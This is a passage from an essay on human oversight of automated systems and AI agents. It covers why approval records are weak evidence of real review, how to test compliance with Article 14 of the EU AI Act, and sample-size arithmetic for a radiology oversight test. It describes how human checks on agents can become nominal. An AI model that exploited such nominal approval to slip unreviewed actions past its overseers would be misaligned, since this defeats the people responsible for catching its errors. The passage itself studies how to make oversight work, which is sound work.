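1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. Random checks therefore work well for repeated faults that people can repair later, while actions that nobody can undo need approval beforehand.

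The speed objection thus has some force for agents, but for a different reason from the one Sheridan gave. People have time to press a button for each action, but not to understand what they are approving. A record of approvals is therefore poor evidence of oversight. If 99 percent of an agent's proposals are good, a careful user and a careless one may both approve about 99 percent of them. An employer would need to know how they handled the other 1 percent to tell them apart.

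### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green proposed that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification. This would shift the burden of proof to the agencies. Under a policy that only prescribes human review, critics have to show that the review fails, usually after people have been harmed.

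The 2025 position paper on testing compliance with Article 14 considers methods ranging from simple checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight is effective. An inspector with a checklist could confirm in a morning that the hospital's program has an override button, that its manual describes automation bias and that the radiologists have attended a course. The hospital could pass all three checks even if its radiologists never disagreed with the program. An empirical test would give the radiologists scans with known diagnoses and count how many of the program's errors they corrected and how many of its correct answers they changed to wrong ones.

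Such a test costs much more. To estimate the share of errors that people catch to within about 10 percentage points either way, with the usual 95 percent confidence, the hospital needs up to

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

errors. If the program is wrong on 5 percent of scans, that means about 1,900 scans. Researchers can save time by adding extra errors, but reviewers who meet an error on every third scan may become more alert than they would be on an ordinary day. The rarer the errors, the more expensive a realistic test becomes, and the more likely it is that reviewers have stopped looking.

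Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so even a good test would have no set pass mark. The most informative test would compare the radiologists alone, the program alone and both together. If the two together made as many serious mistakes as the program alone, the hospital might still want a doctor to explain the diagnosis and answer the patient's questions, but it should not count that doctor as protection against the program's errors.
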